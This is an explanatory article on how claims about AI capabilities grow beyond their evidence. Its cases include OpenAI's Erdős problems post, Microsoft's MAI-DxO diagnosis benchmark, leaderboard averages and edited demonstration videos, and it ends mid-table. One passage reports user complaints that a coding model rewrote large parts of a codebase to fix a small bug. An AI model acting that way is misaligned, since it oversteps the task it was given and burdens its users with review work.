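# Overclaiming and scope creep in public statements about AI capabilities and safety

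## What is an overclaim, and how does the scope of a claim grow?

An *overclaim* is a statement stronger or broader than the evidence its speaker offered for it at the time. *Scope creep* is the broadening of a claim as people repeat it, often without any of them stating a falsehood. Public statements about artificial intelligence (AI) usually reach people through several intermediaries. Researchers test a model on a set of tasks and write up the scores, a communications team turns the write-up into a launch post, journalists report on the post, and officials and investors read the journalists' reports. Someone shortens the statement at every step, and the qualifications tend to be cut first.

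A *claim* here is any assertion about what an AI system can do, what it has done or how safe it is. *Evidence* is anything observed, tested, proved or replicated that bears on the claim. The *scope* of a claim is the range of systems, tasks, settings and dates the speaker means it to cover. After the same test, one person might say "This model answered 80 of these 100 chemistry questions in May, using a calculator" and another might say "AI has mastered chemistry", which has a far larger scope. An *underclaim* is a statement that AI can do less than the evidence shows. The most common form is "AI fails at X" from someone who has tested only one weak model.

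Much of the evidence comes from *benchmarks*, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. How much a benchmark score supports depends on the test's *construct validity* (whether it measures the ability in its name) and on *elicitation* (the prompts, tools, reasoning settings and number of attempts that testers used to draw performance out of the model). Developers publish results in a *model card*, a short document that states a model's intended uses, test results and limits. For frontier models, the most capable ones, they usually write a *system card*, a long report on capabilities, risks and safeguards. *Claim-scoping* means stating explicitly what a result does and does not show, in a card or anywhere else.

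### Lies, errors and failed forecasts

Overclaiming differs from lying in that the speaker may believe the claim. Outsiders can rarely establish what a speaker believed, so it is more useful to compare the statement with the evidence than to judge motive. Overclaiming also differs from error, which is a flaw in the evidence itself. If a scoring script marks wrong answers as right, a researcher who carefully reports the resulting score has made a mistake but has not overclaimed.

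Forecasts need more care, because a forecast that later comes true was still an overclaim if the evidence at the time did not support it. In July 1958 the US Navy showed reporters the perceptron, a learning program by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt and an early ancestor of today's neural networks. *The New York Times* described the "embryo" of a computer that the Navy expected to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. The reporters had watched a machine learn to tell right from left after fifty attempts. Computers now talk, see and write, and some robots walk, but learning to tell right from left was not enough evidence for the forecast in 1958.

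### The parts of a claim

Li (2026), in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, offers an unusually detailed account of how a claim comes to exceed its evidence. Li writes a scientific claim as

$$C = \text{Claim}(h, s, b, m)$$

where *h* is the hypothesis, *s* the strength with which the speaker asserts it, *b* the boundary (the population, assay, benchmark or material for which it is supposed to hold) and *m* the modal status. The verb mostly carries the modal status: a result may be possible, supported, demonstrated, explained, discovered or translated into use. Strength and modal status overlap a good deal in Li's own definitions. The boundary is the part to watch in most of the cases below.

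Li states one hypothesis at four levels of strength. The weak claim is that an AI system proposed a candidate mechanism that a laboratory could test. The moderate claim is that experiments supported the candidate *in vitro*, in specified cell lines and under specified conditions. The strong claim is that the mechanism establishes a general principle of the disease. The overstrong claim is that the system discovered a clinically validated therapy. Google's Co-Scientist, a group of AI agents that generate and rank hypotheses, is a real example. It produced drug candidates for acute myeloid leukaemia. Experts guided the validation, and selected candidates acted against tumour cells in particular cell lines. That supports the moderate claim. A shorter headline version, "AI discovers new leukaemia treatments", is close to the overstrong claim.

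For reporting purposes Li adds a ladder of seven levels:

| Level | What the speaker may assert | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | AI proposed a possible mechanism or candidate | Plausibility, consistency with the literature |
| L1 | A model or simulation supports it | Computational validation, baselines, checks for leaked data |
| L2 | It holds in this experimental system | A controlled experiment, statistics |
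| L3 | Independent data or experiments support it | Another laboratory, cohort or dataset |
| L4 | The mechanism is stable under intervention | Perturbation, negative controls |
| L5 | The regularity holds across conditions, within stated boundaries | Replication in several contexts |
| L6 | The finding can support a drug, material or engineering use | Safety, efficacy, external validation |

Each field has to decide for itself what evidence each rung requires. A proof checked by a trusted computer program may justify calling a result a theorem without replication, while no amount of cell-culture work justifies a clinical claim. Li judges that much of the evidence in AI-driven science lies around L1 to L3 and that public language can drift towards L4 to L6. Li's paper is conceptual and does not survey announcements, so this is an informed impression rather than a count.

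Li also expresses the mismatch as a quantity. Let Req(*C*) be the evidence that a claim needs, Sup(*E*, *C*) the support that the evidence *E* gives it, and ℓ a rule that a field adopts for turning each into a number. The excess, which Li calls epistemic debt, is

$$\text{Debt}(C,E) = \max\{0,\ \ell(\text{Req}(C)) - \ell(\text{Sup}(E,C))\}$$

A speaker can eliminate the debt by gathering more evidence or, without further research, by weakening the claim, narrowing its boundary or choosing a more modest verb. The formula is less exact than it looks, because there is no universal ℓ, and Li warns against mistaking the score for a theory of evidence. The list of what goes into support is more useful than the formula. It includes how direct the test was, how independent it was of the system that produced the hypothesis, whether others could reproduce the result, how large the effect was, whether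 the test isolates a cause, whether the result holds in other settings, and what happened in the failed cases.

Li says that evidence "licenses" a claim when it gives people grounds to make it. A licensed claim can still turn out false, and a claim can be true before anyone has grounds to make it. Li also separates the literal claim, which is the sentence as written, from the implied claim that readers take from a title, chart or press release. The implied claim may go far beyond the evidence even when the literal one stays within it, so a claim can grow in scope without anyone writing a false sentence.

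### Ten Erdős problems in October 2025

The mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996) posed hundreds of problems, which another mathematician, Thomas Bloom, has catalogued since 2023 on a website that marks each as open or solved. In October 2025, Mehtaab Sawhney of Columbia University noticed that number 339 looked too easy to still be open. Sawhney entered it into ChatGPT, which returned a reference to an existing solution (Howlett, 2026, *AI uncovers solutions to Erdős problems, moving closer to transforming math*). Sawhney and Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, then found lost solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11.

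The public wording then changed in three steps, all posted on X and quoted in eWeek's *Math-etic! GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025). On 12 October Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI wrote that GPT-5-pro, a version of the company's language model GPT-5, was "superhuman at literature search". He added that it had "solved" problem 339 (the quotation marks are Bubeck's) by finding that someone had solved it 20 years earlier. This claim is about searching, and hardly anyone could read it as saying that the model had produced a proof.

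Sellke followed with a post about ten problems "listed as open" and "significant partial progress" on eleven others. The wording was accurate because "listed as open" limits the claim to a problem's status on a list. But a newcomer could not tell from it who keeps the list or how a problem gets onto it.

Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then wrote, "GPT-5 just found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", and added that all of them had "been open for decades". Replacing "listed as open" with "previously unsolved" widened the claim's boundary from one website to all of mathematics. The verb "found" also changed the hypothesis, because it can mean either looking up a solution or working one out. A reporter for The Decoder identified "found solutions" as the ambiguous phrase.

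Bloom called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation". Bloom explained that GPT-5 had found papers, and that "open" on the site meant only that Bloom knew of no paper with a solution. *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (Nusca, 2025) reports that the original post disappeared and that OpenAI staff who had amplified it apologised. The post looks like an honest misreading of a colleague. By the terms above, it was an overclaim whatever Weil believed, and it was also false.

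Some of the criticism was also overstated. In *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, Olson (2025) wrote for Bloomberg that the model had scraped answers off the internet and "regurgitated them as its own". Bubeck's post and Sawhney's account both contradict "as its own", since both describe the model pointing to someone else's work. Bloom had more reason than most to be annoyed, but he still thought the model's literature searching was "useful and impressive enough" without the embellishment.

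AI systems have since solved Erdős problems that really were open. By February 2026, Howlett could report at least two original proofs. In September the research group Epoch AI tested models on 68 unsolved problems that Bloom had picked as significant and difficult. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved five of them at least once, according to *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). These results don't make Weil's post correct, because it was about GPT-5 and ten particular problems whose solutions mathematicians had already published. GPT-5's ten successful searches for those solutions also didn't support the broader claim that readers took from the post, that AI could now solve open problems.

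The same dating rule applies to sceptical claims. Howlett also wrote in February that AI was "still nowhere near being able to solve major open problems in math". That statement was out of date by September, when Epoch AI could cite an OpenAI model's resolution of Erdős's unit distance conjecture. But it should be judged against the results public in February, and by that standard it was fairly accurate.

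### Other ways for scope to grow

The grammatical subject is probably the easiest part of a claim to inflate, because "AI" is shorter than the name of any model. In its benchmark run, Epoch AI gave five models one attempt at each of the 68 problems. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models (two earlier GPT models and two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable) solved none. A careless writer could summarize the same table as "AI solves major open problems" or "AI fails at open problems", depending on which row they used.

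A claim can also grow when the best result is presented as the usual one, as when "up to" becomes "typically". After the benchmark run, Epoch AI kept testing Astra with larger budgets and varied set-ups, which brought the total to five solutions. Two of the five came in only one attempt out of three. Compute for all the attempts cost more than $220,000, against roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run. "Two of 68" and "five of 68" are both true of the same model, but they describe its results under different elicitation. Epoch AI's staff evidently saw the risk of confusing them, because they repeatedly stated that the extra attempts do not count towards the benchmark score.

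A claim's scope also grows when a company treats a test score as evidence that a model can do a job. *A natural language interface for everyday life* (Zhang, Blodgett and Markl, 2026) studied the marketing pages of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. On its page for GPT-5, OpenAI promised "expert-level intelligence in everyone's hands". The supporting scores included a mathematics competition for American high-school students and a "PhD level" question-answering benchmark. OpenAI also cited an in-house test of "economically important tasks", which is more relevant to the claim. Experts answer questions, but they also choose which questions are worth asking, notice when the data are wrong and take responsibility for mistakes, and a question-answering score measures little of that.

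A claim about one setting can become a claim about all settings, and the wider claim can understate what an AI can do. Models in Epoch AI's benchmark must write their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, and each has $300 to spend per problem. The proof of the unit distance result took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose. Translating it into Lean later took 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because the argument relied on a deep theorem that nobody had formalised. A model could therefore find a correct argument and still score zero. Anyone who reports Astra's 3% without the Lean requirement and the budget has widened the claim, and has probably made the model look weaker than it is.

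### Growth by naming

Sometimes a name widens a claim before anyone has asserted anything. In the 1976 essay "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity", the AI researcher Drew McDermott complained that programmers were fond of "wishful mnemonics". They would call the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND and so assume what they had to show. McDermott's remedy was to call it G0034 instead and see whether anyone still believed that it understood. On this view, the General Problem Solver, a program from the 1950s, should have been called "Local Feature-Guided Network Searcher". Two decades later Philip Agre made a related point, which Zhang and colleagues revive, about the "elasticity" of words such as "learning" and "planning". In a technical paper, such a word refers to a specific algorithm but also to anything that people could plausibly describe with it. An author can demonstrate something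 about the algorithm and let readers think it applies to the everyday activity.

In September 2026 President Donald Trump signed an executive order, The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". Giella (2026) notes in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the industry typically uses "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. But the order gives the new term the existing statutory definition of AI, a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives that humans have set, which would seem to include a spam filter.

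The order's drafters justify the new name by what "today's frontier systems" can do, but apply it to every system the statute covers. This usage cannot be literally false, because the order defines the words. However, it implies that the name is accurate, which can be false, and Trump made that claim explicit in December when he called the name "a much more accurate term". The best systems of 2026 do things few people expected so soon, which could justify applying the name to them, but not to the others. Representative Ted Lieu of California drew roughly that line when he predicted that Congress would reserve "SI" for frontier language models at or near superintelligence.

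Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, reported that the order left existing legal definitions unchanged for now. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, reported that it also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a new definition. If Congress were to adopt a definition with a higher bar, the name would apply to fewer systems and describe them more accurately. Meanwhile, usage is inconsistent. Giella found a State Department page that describes an initiative as an effort on "Super Intelligence" and later uses "AI" four times. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence".

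### Who gains from the wider version

AI laboratories depend on venture capital and government investment, and Zhang and colleagues, drawing on earlier scholarship, argue that stories about what AI will do are essential to such an industry. Two resulting habits are *AI washing*, which means making false or exaggerated statements to customers or investors about a product's use of AI or its abilities, and *safetywashing*, which means presenting general capability gains, or work with little bearing on safety, as progress in safety. Researchers compete for jobs, grants and attention, and it is harder to interest people in a result about one model in one setting than in a result about language models in general. Journalists need headlines and usually cannot rerun the tests. Epoch AI observes that, in mathematics at least, the most impressive results have come from inside companies that disclosed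 little about their experiments, so outsiders often cannot tell how many attempts failed.

Critics also write for an audience, and some of their claims are very broad, such as the "con" and "snake oil" framings that Zhang and colleagues find in the critical literature. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called the Erdős episode "embarrassing", and Yann LeCun, then Meta's AI chief, joked about it. Both worked for rivals of OpenAI and had a commercial interest in its discomfort, but this time their criticism was accurate. Weil's post was about as open to correction as a claim about AI can be, because it concerned a public list whose keeper, Bloom, was on X, and competitors were watching. When a company reports a score on its own private test, no outsider is in Bloom's position to correct it.

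Zhang and colleagues would consider much of this beside the point. They argue that claims about AI capabilities serve their economic purpose whether they are true, false or inflated, and that challenging the industry's power requires political action as well as corrected narratives. They may well be right about why broad claims persist, but a hospital deciding whether to buy a diagnostic system still needs to know what the test showed.

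### The constraint test

Stating a limit on a claim is much easier than knowing whether the limit had any effect. The *constraint test* consists of four questions about any stated limit: Did the speaker keep to it? Did reports include it? Did users act within it? If someone breached it, did anyone correct the breach?

Sellke's phrase "listed as open" is a small test case. Sellke included that qualifier, but Weil, a senior colleague at the same company, dropped it in the next retelling. The reports in *Fortune* and eWeek did explain what "open" meant on Bloom's site, but only after Bloom had explained it and the overclaim had become the story. The correction was quick and public. Weil's post came down, and staff apologised. There is little evidence of how the claim affected users, since none of the coverage identifies anyone who chose a tool or funded a project because of what Weil wrote.

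## How do benchmark headlines say more than the scores show?

Most of the exaggeration in benchmark headlines is in the words around the score. The score itself looks harder to exaggerate than a phrase like "found solutions", because anyone can copy a number correctly. One result from Microsoft is a useful example because the company published the details and repeated the experiment under fairer conditions a year later.

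In June 2025, King and Nori (2025) announced in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* that Microsoft's MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) could correctly diagnose "up to 85%" of very difficult medical cases, more than four times the rate of experienced physicians. The system has a language model play five doctors who argue over which questions to ask, which tests to order and when to commit to a diagnosis.

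Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) describe the test behind the announcement in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*. They turned 304 case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into interactive exercises. The AI or the physician starts with two or three sentences about a patient. A separate language model has the full file and releases a finding only when asked. Another model grades the final diagnosis from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counts as correct. The grader was OpenAI's o3, which also powered the best version of MAI-DxO. But Microsoft's physicians regraded 112 of the diagnoses and disagreed with o3's grade on only five, mostly because they thought it was too strict.

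This experiment is better than those behind most benchmark headlines, but the claim "four times better than doctors" still relied on several inferences that the experiment didn't support.

### What the tasks stand for

The 304 journal cases stand in for diagnosis, just as a set of word problems stands in for mathematical reasoning. The first thing a headline adds to the score is the assumption that the test has construct validity, meaning that it measures the ability it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), the largest study so far of construct validity in language-model benchmarks, splits a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In the well-known benchmark GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the final answer matches exactly. A score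 supports a claim about the phenomenon only to the extent that the task tests the phenomenon and the metric captures performance on the task.

Twenty-nine experts read 445 papers from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences, each introducing a new or substantially changed benchmark. About 78% of the papers defined what they meant to measure, but 48% of those definitions were contested, such as those of "harmlessness" in some safety benchmarks. Fewer than one benchmark in ten used complete real-world tasks, and at least 27% included some questions because they were easy to obtain. Only 53% of the papers offered any evidence that the test measured what its name suggested, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when they compared models.

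Some benchmarks reuse questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators, because they are convenient. The people who set the competition choose numbers that work out neatly by hand, so a model's score is little evidence of how well it handles numbers that don't. The review by Bean and colleagues is more favorable to GSM8K, which it describes as a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics. Models do noticeably worse on newly written questions of the same type, though, which suggests that some were trained on the originals. Bean and colleagues object to presenting results on "math problems" as evidence of "logical reasoning".

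When two experts coded the same paper for the review, their agreement was only moderate (a kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give). The review also covers only conference papers up to 2024, so it leaves out the tests that companies build themselves and report in launch posts. Those tests could be better or worse.

The journal that Microsoft drew its cases from picks hard, instructive ones. None of the patients is healthy or has a trivial condition, so the benchmark can't measure how often the system would diagnose a disease that isn't there. Nori and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which is serious for a tool that people with ordinary headaches might one day use.

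### How testers get the best number

The same cases gave several different scores depending on how the researchers set up the model:

| Set-up | Correct | Average cost of tests per case |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3, plain prompt | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 in MAI-DxO, with a budget | 79.9% | about $2,400 |
| o3 in MAI-DxO, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| o3 in MAI-DxO, several panels pooled | 85.5% | $7,184 |
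| Physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |

The headline figure came from the last of the AI rows. In that set-up, several panels of simulated doctors work through the case independently and another panel chooses among their answers, so the "85%" reflects multiple attempts at each patient. OpenAI's o3 also accounts for most of that score. Microsoft's system added 3.3 points to o3's score when it ran once, which was not statistically significant, and 6.9 points when it ran several times, which was. It improved weaker models' scores much more.

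The table matters most for the cost claim. King and Nori's opening paragraph gives the 85% and then adds that MAI-DxO reaches the right diagnosis "more cost-effectively than physicians". A cheaper set-up did beat the physicians on both accuracy and cost, but the one that scored 85.5% spent about 2.4 times as much on tests as they did. Each statement is true of some version of the system, but a reader who combines them pictures a version that nobody tested. The research paper's abstract avoids this by first giving the 80% accuracy figure together with the saving, and then giving 85.5% separately.

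Meta produced a more extreme case in April 2025, when it released its Llama 4 models. Arena, then called LMArena, is a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers, and it turns the votes into a rating similar to a chess player's. Meta advertised a rating of 1417 for Llama 4 Maverick, which put it second on the board. Meta disclosed in small print that the entry was an "experimental chat version", which it had tuned for conversation. Developers could download a different version, which ranked 32nd when Arena's operators added it. The operators said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer, and they changed their rules.

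Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a study led by Shivalika Singh, reported that Meta had tested 27 private variants on Arena before the release. Arena's operators disputed parts of the study. Publishing only the best of many variants can also inflate a score, whatever the company's motives. If 27 variants are equally good and each rating carries some random error, the highest rating will on average be about two standard errors above the true value. With a standard error of 10 rating points, a company that publishes only its best variant gains about 20 points from chance alone.

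### Better than whom?

The "four times" figure depends on the physicians' score as well as the machine's. An older case shows how much the choice of human comparison group can matter even when the machine's score stays the same. In March 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam, the licensing test for American lawyers, with a score of 298 out of 400, around the top 10% of test takers. The percentile was an estimate, and in 2024 the researcher Eric Martínez traced it to figures from a February exam in Illinois. Many people who take the exam in February failed it in July, and they tend to score lower.

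Martínez put GPT-4 below the 69th percentile among candidates in a July sitting and at roughly the 62nd among first-time candidates. Among people who passed, it was at about the 48th percentile overall and the 15th on the essays. Martínez also had doubts about how the essays had been graded. Still, 298 was a comfortable pass, and a year earlier it would have astonished most people in the field. The score alone supported the claim "GPT-4 passes the bar exam", without a percentile. The percentile compared GPT-4 with exam candidates, who were not yet lawyers and many of whom never would be, but many people heard it as "better than 90% of lawyers".

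The physicians in Microsoft's test were 17 primary-care doctors and four hospital generalists, with a median of 12 years' experience. They attempted only the 56 most recent cases, while the AI scores cover all 304. This difference doesn't favor the AI, which tended to do slightly better on the 56. The working conditions are a bigger issue. The researchers told the physicians not to use search engines, language models or any other online source, and the physicians also worked without colleagues or textbooks. Banning the web made sense because the journal's cases and their answers are online. But a family doctor who sees a puzzling illness looks things up and then refers the patient to a specialist, and this test allowed neither. The physicians scored 19.9% on average, and the best scored 41%.

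King and Nori disclose the restriction near the end of the announcement, after the results and the chart, and say it allowed "a fair comparison to raw human performance". That phrase isn't unreasonable, but "raw human performance" is a much odder thing to measure than "experienced physicians" in the opening paragraph suggests.

Press reports differed in which of the announcement's qualifications they kept. *Microsoft claims its AI tool can diagnose complex medical cases* (Mikhail, 2025) ran in *Fortune* under a headline that ended "four times more accurately than doctors". It attributed the claim to Microsoft and kept the word "complex", but left out the conditions. It also wrongly described MAI-DxO as "trained using" the American medical licensing exam, which the announcement had mentioned only as an older kind of test that models now passed too easily. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in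 a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*, a trade-press report, did include the limit, in brackets straight after the doctors' score, and its headline also included a question about whether Microsoft was right.

### The same test with textbooks

In October 2026 Microsoft published a new version of the study in *Science*, with stronger language models underneath and a second group of physicians who could use textbooks and web search. The figures below for that year come from the Korean news site iNews24, where 박 (2026), in *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, reported both groups:

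| Test | MAI-DxO | Physicians | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, journal cases, no references | 85.5% | 19.9% | 4.3 |
| 2026, journal cases, no references | 83% | 22% | 3.8 |
| 2026, journal cases, textbooks and web search | 83% | 36% | 2.3 |
| 2026, emergency-department cases | 80% | 47% | 1.7 |

With references, the physicians scored 14 points higher but still trailed the AI by 47. The conditions had therefore inflated the 2025 headline, as its critics said, but they did not create the AI's lead. The emergency cases matter even more, because Nori and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they didn't know whether the gains would carry over to everyday illness. The later result is evidence that a good part of them do, at least for the kind of patient who goes to an emergency department.

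The ratio shrinks as the cases get more ordinary, mostly because physicians do better on ordinary cases, so a ratio from one setting is a poor guide to another. The sub-headline on 박's article describes the system as 3.7 times more accurate than doctors in rare diseases *and emergencies*, but the body says "up to 3.7 times" and gives the emergency figure as 1.7. By dropping "up to", the sub-headline presents the closed-book result for the hardest cases as a result about emergency care.

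Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) was more careful. It described the tool as "more than twice as accurate as general physicians" on "complex medical cases", which uses the fairer comparison and specifies the kind of doctor. The difference from 2025 is probably partly due to the reporter, but it must also have helped that a fairer figure was now available, as it had not been in 2025.

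Specialists or teams of doctors usually handle cases this hard, but neither took part in the comparison, as Сизов (2026) points out in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*. Nori and colleagues had themselves asked in 2025 whether a system with such broad knowledge should be compared with one physician or with a whole hospital's physicians. Microsoft nevertheless called its October announcement *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). Beating generalists who work alone by a wide margin is a real achievement, but it doesn't show how the system would compare with a specialist. Microsoft has since begun a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, which should be more informative than further tests on journal cases.

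### What an average can hide

Everything so far concerned a single benchmark. Launch posts and leaderboards usually combine several, and combining adds a claim of its own.

Suppose model A scores 70 on nine datasets and 90 on a tenth, while model B scores 71 on all ten. Then

$$\bar{A} = \frac{9 \times 70 + 90}{10} = 72, \qquad \bar{B} = 71$$

and a company could truthfully announce A as the model with the best average. Most people would take that to mean that A is usually the better model. But B wins on nine datasets out of ten.

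In *Position*, a conference paper about the phrase "state of the art", Oh (2026) argues that besides a higher mean, readers expect a meaningfully large improvement, wins on most tasks, and a ranking that would survive small changes to the benchmark. Oh proposes a simple test for each. Let $\delta_i$ be A's lead over B on dataset $i$, which here is −1 on nine datasets and +19 on one.

The size test divides the average lead by the spread of the leads, a quantity called Cohen's *d*:

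$$d = \frac{\bar{\delta}}{s_\delta} = \frac{1}{6.32} \approx 0.16$$

Oh requires more than 0.2, the usual threshold for a small effect, so A fails. To pass the consistency test, A must win more than 60% of the datasets, but it wins only 10%. The stability test measures the fraction of datasets that would have to be removed to flip the ranking, which must be more than 20%. Removing the tenth dataset leaves A on 70 and B on 71, so the fraction is 10% and A fails again.

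These results don't make B the better model. If each dataset had 100 questions, the random error on one model's score would be about four or five points, so B's nine one-point wins would individually mean nothing, while A's 19-point win would be well beyond random error. A would clearly be the better choice for someone whose work resembles the tenth dataset. But calling A "best" omits the only interesting fact in the results. "A has the highest mean, because of one dataset" is accurate and only a few words longer.

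Oh applied the tests to ten public leaderboards, comparing every pair among the top 20 models on each (14 on two of them). Across the ten boards, the model with the better mean failed at least one test in 52% of 1,702 pairs. The rate was lowest, at 39%, on a leaderboard for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and highest, at 75%, on a board for time-series forecasting. The forecasting rate also depended on the scoring rule. It was 62% when the same models were scored on the same datasets with a rule that punishes large errors less severely.

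Oh's own headline figure needs careful wording too. On both of the boards devoted to language models the rate was under half, 39% and 44%, so quoting "more than half" about chatbots widens the claim. A pair counts as fragile if it fails any one of three tests, which is easier than it sounds. Cohen's *d* divides the average lead by how much the lead varies between tasks, so a benchmark that deliberately mixes very different tasks tends to produce low values even if every individual score is precise. Oh leaves open whether a failure points to weak evidence or just to a varied benchmark. Either way, it is misleading to call a model "better" when it is only better on average.

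On the MMLU leaderboard, the failure rate was highest among the top ten models and fell as Oh included lower-ranked models. The rankings are therefore least reliable at the top, which is the part that gets headlines. Adding more tasks doesn't clearly help, since the rates stayed about the same whether Oh used seven subjects or all 57.

### Charts

During the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI showed a bar chart of coding scores in which the new model's bar, marked 52.8%, was taller than the bar marked 69.1%. Viewers spotted the mistake within minutes because the numbers were printed on the bars. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, called it a "mega chart screwup", and the chart in the written announcement was correct.

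Misleading charts are harder to spot when their bars or points are accurate. Microsoft's 2025 announcement plotted accuracy against the cost of tests, with the AI systems as coloured points near the top and a red cross far below. The caption identified the cross as "the average performance of 21 practicing physicians". It didn't mention that the physicians were barred from using references, which the announcement says three paragraphs later. People often share a chart without the text around it.

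The launch of Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 shows how one honest set of results can support different rankings. Anthropic wrote in *Introducing Claude Opus 5* (2026) that the model "comes close to" the company's Fable 5 at half the price. The announcement's charts show how performance changes with the effort setting, which controls how much computing the model uses on a task. On CursorBench, a coding test, Opus 5 at maximum effort came within 0.5% of Fable 5's peak at half the cost per task. A reader looking for the highest score on such a chart will pick Fable 5, while one looking for the best score within a fixed budget will pick Opus 5, at least at the higher effort settings.

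The text around the charts was less precise. Anthropic called Opus 5 "the new state-of-the-art" on coding and knowledge-work evaluations "like" two that it named, and added that the model trailed Mythos 5 on cybersecurity. The cybersecurity exception limits the claim well, but "like" is looser, because CursorBench is also a coding evaluation and Opus 5 fell a little short of the best score on it, according to the post. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 5, its fourth model in two months*, then put the stronger reading in the headline, where the model "tops Fable 5 on most benchmarks". This may well be an accurate count of the published scores, but it gives buyers a different impression from "comes close to".

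According to *Opus 5冲上第一，还需要Fable 5吗？* (2026), from the Chinese outlet Huxiu, a third-party ranking put Opus 5 first with 61 points, one ahead of Fable 5. Huxiu called the lead narrow and reported that Fable 5 still did better on long, complicated jobs. As in the worked example, but on a smaller scale, the model with the top average is the wrong choice for some of the people reading the ranking.

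The most probing criticism of Anthropic's launch material is *Both Columns, One Vendor* (Maier, 2026), which examines the page comparing Opus 5.5 with the company's previous model. Maier objects that one company supplies both sides of the comparison and customers have no way to check either. Maier still calls the page a good document, clear and specific, and says outright that the complaint isn't about dishonesty. Maier also notes that within a week of Opus 5's launch, users were complaining that it rewrote large parts of a codebase to fix a small bug and created more review work than it saved. User complaints are weak evidence of how often something happens, but these describe extra work that a coding benchmark won't measure if it only checks whether the final program works.

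### What the scores are good for

Benchmark scores are still useful, and calling them worthless would be a larger overclaim than most of the ones above. Benchmarks let people who have never met compare models on identical questions. They are also cheap to run. Running MAI-DxO's language model cost Microsoft about 15 cents per case, while the physicians spent nearly 12 minutes on each.

Benchmark scores usually point in the right direction, too. Oh accepts that mean scores help people find good models, and objects only to using them as proof of superiority. The MMLU analysis that found unreliable rankings at the top found more reliable ones between strong and middling models, so a leaderboard is a decent way to make a shortlist. Microsoft's 2025 test was unrepresentative and its human comparison was lopsided, but it correctly indicated that these systems had become much better at diagnosis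 than a generalist working alone.

A score can stop being informative because models improve. GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks from 2018, lasted about a year before its creators replaced it with the harder SuperGLUE. GSM8K and MMLU also stopped being informative, but more slowly. In Oh's January 2025 snapshot of the MMLU leaderboard, the top two models were 0.07 percentage points apart. King and Nori described scores on the medical licensing exam as near-perfect by mid-2025, which was partly why they built a new test. Hugging Face, which hosts a large collection of open models, replaced all six tests on its Open LLM Leaderboard in June 2024 and retired the leaderboard in March 2025.

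Old tests often stay in use for ranking after the top models score close to the maximum, and they can then mislead in either direction. A launch post can present a lead of a tenth of a point as a victory. A sceptic can conclude from the same flat scores that progress has stalled, when they are flat only because the models already answer almost every question correctly. Some evaluators have tried to avoid this ceiling by measuring something other than a percentage. METR's "time horizon", for example, is based on how long the tasks that a model can complete would take a person.

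## What have demonstration videos left out?

A demonstration video usually shows one task done once, and viewers don't know how many attempts came before it. A benchmark score comes with a list of tasks and a marking rule, so outsiders can at least question what it means. Genuine footage still proves that a system did something at least once, which may be the most important fact when the ability is new, but viewers usually infer much more than that.

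### What viewers assume

Someone who sees a phone assistant answer a spoken question will normally assume that it answered at the speed shown, that it would do about as well on the next question, that nobody helped it, and that the phone on sale can do the same. The company need not state any of this, so these are implied claims in Li's sense, and each can be false even if all the footage is genuine.

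Speed is the easiest to misrepresent, since an editor only has to cut the pauses. Selection can mislead more. Suppose a robot manages a task one time in ten, and a crew films 20 attempts. The chance of getting at least one success on film is

$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88$$

and the published clip will look exactly like a clip of a robot that never fails.

A demonstration may rely on help, such as a hint in the prompt, a map of the route or a person with a remote control. In January 2024 Elon Musk posted a video of Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot, folding a shirt. An operator's gloved hand is visible at the edge of the frame, and Musk added in a follow-up post that Optimus could not yet do this autonomously. Software that can follow a script on the day of filming may also not be ready for release, since customers will ask it for anything.

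### Google's Gemini video

On 6 December 2023 Google introduced Gemini, a family of AI models that take images as well as text, with a video called "Hands-on with Gemini". A person draws, shuffles cups and holds up objects while chatting with the model, which seems to watch and reply aloud without delay. But Google's staff had given the model still frames from the footage and typed prompts. It received no voice or video, according to the BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better*. Many of the prompts appear in *How it's Made* (Chen, 2023), a post by one of Google's creative directors that the company published the same day.

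| Scene | What it looked like | What the model received |
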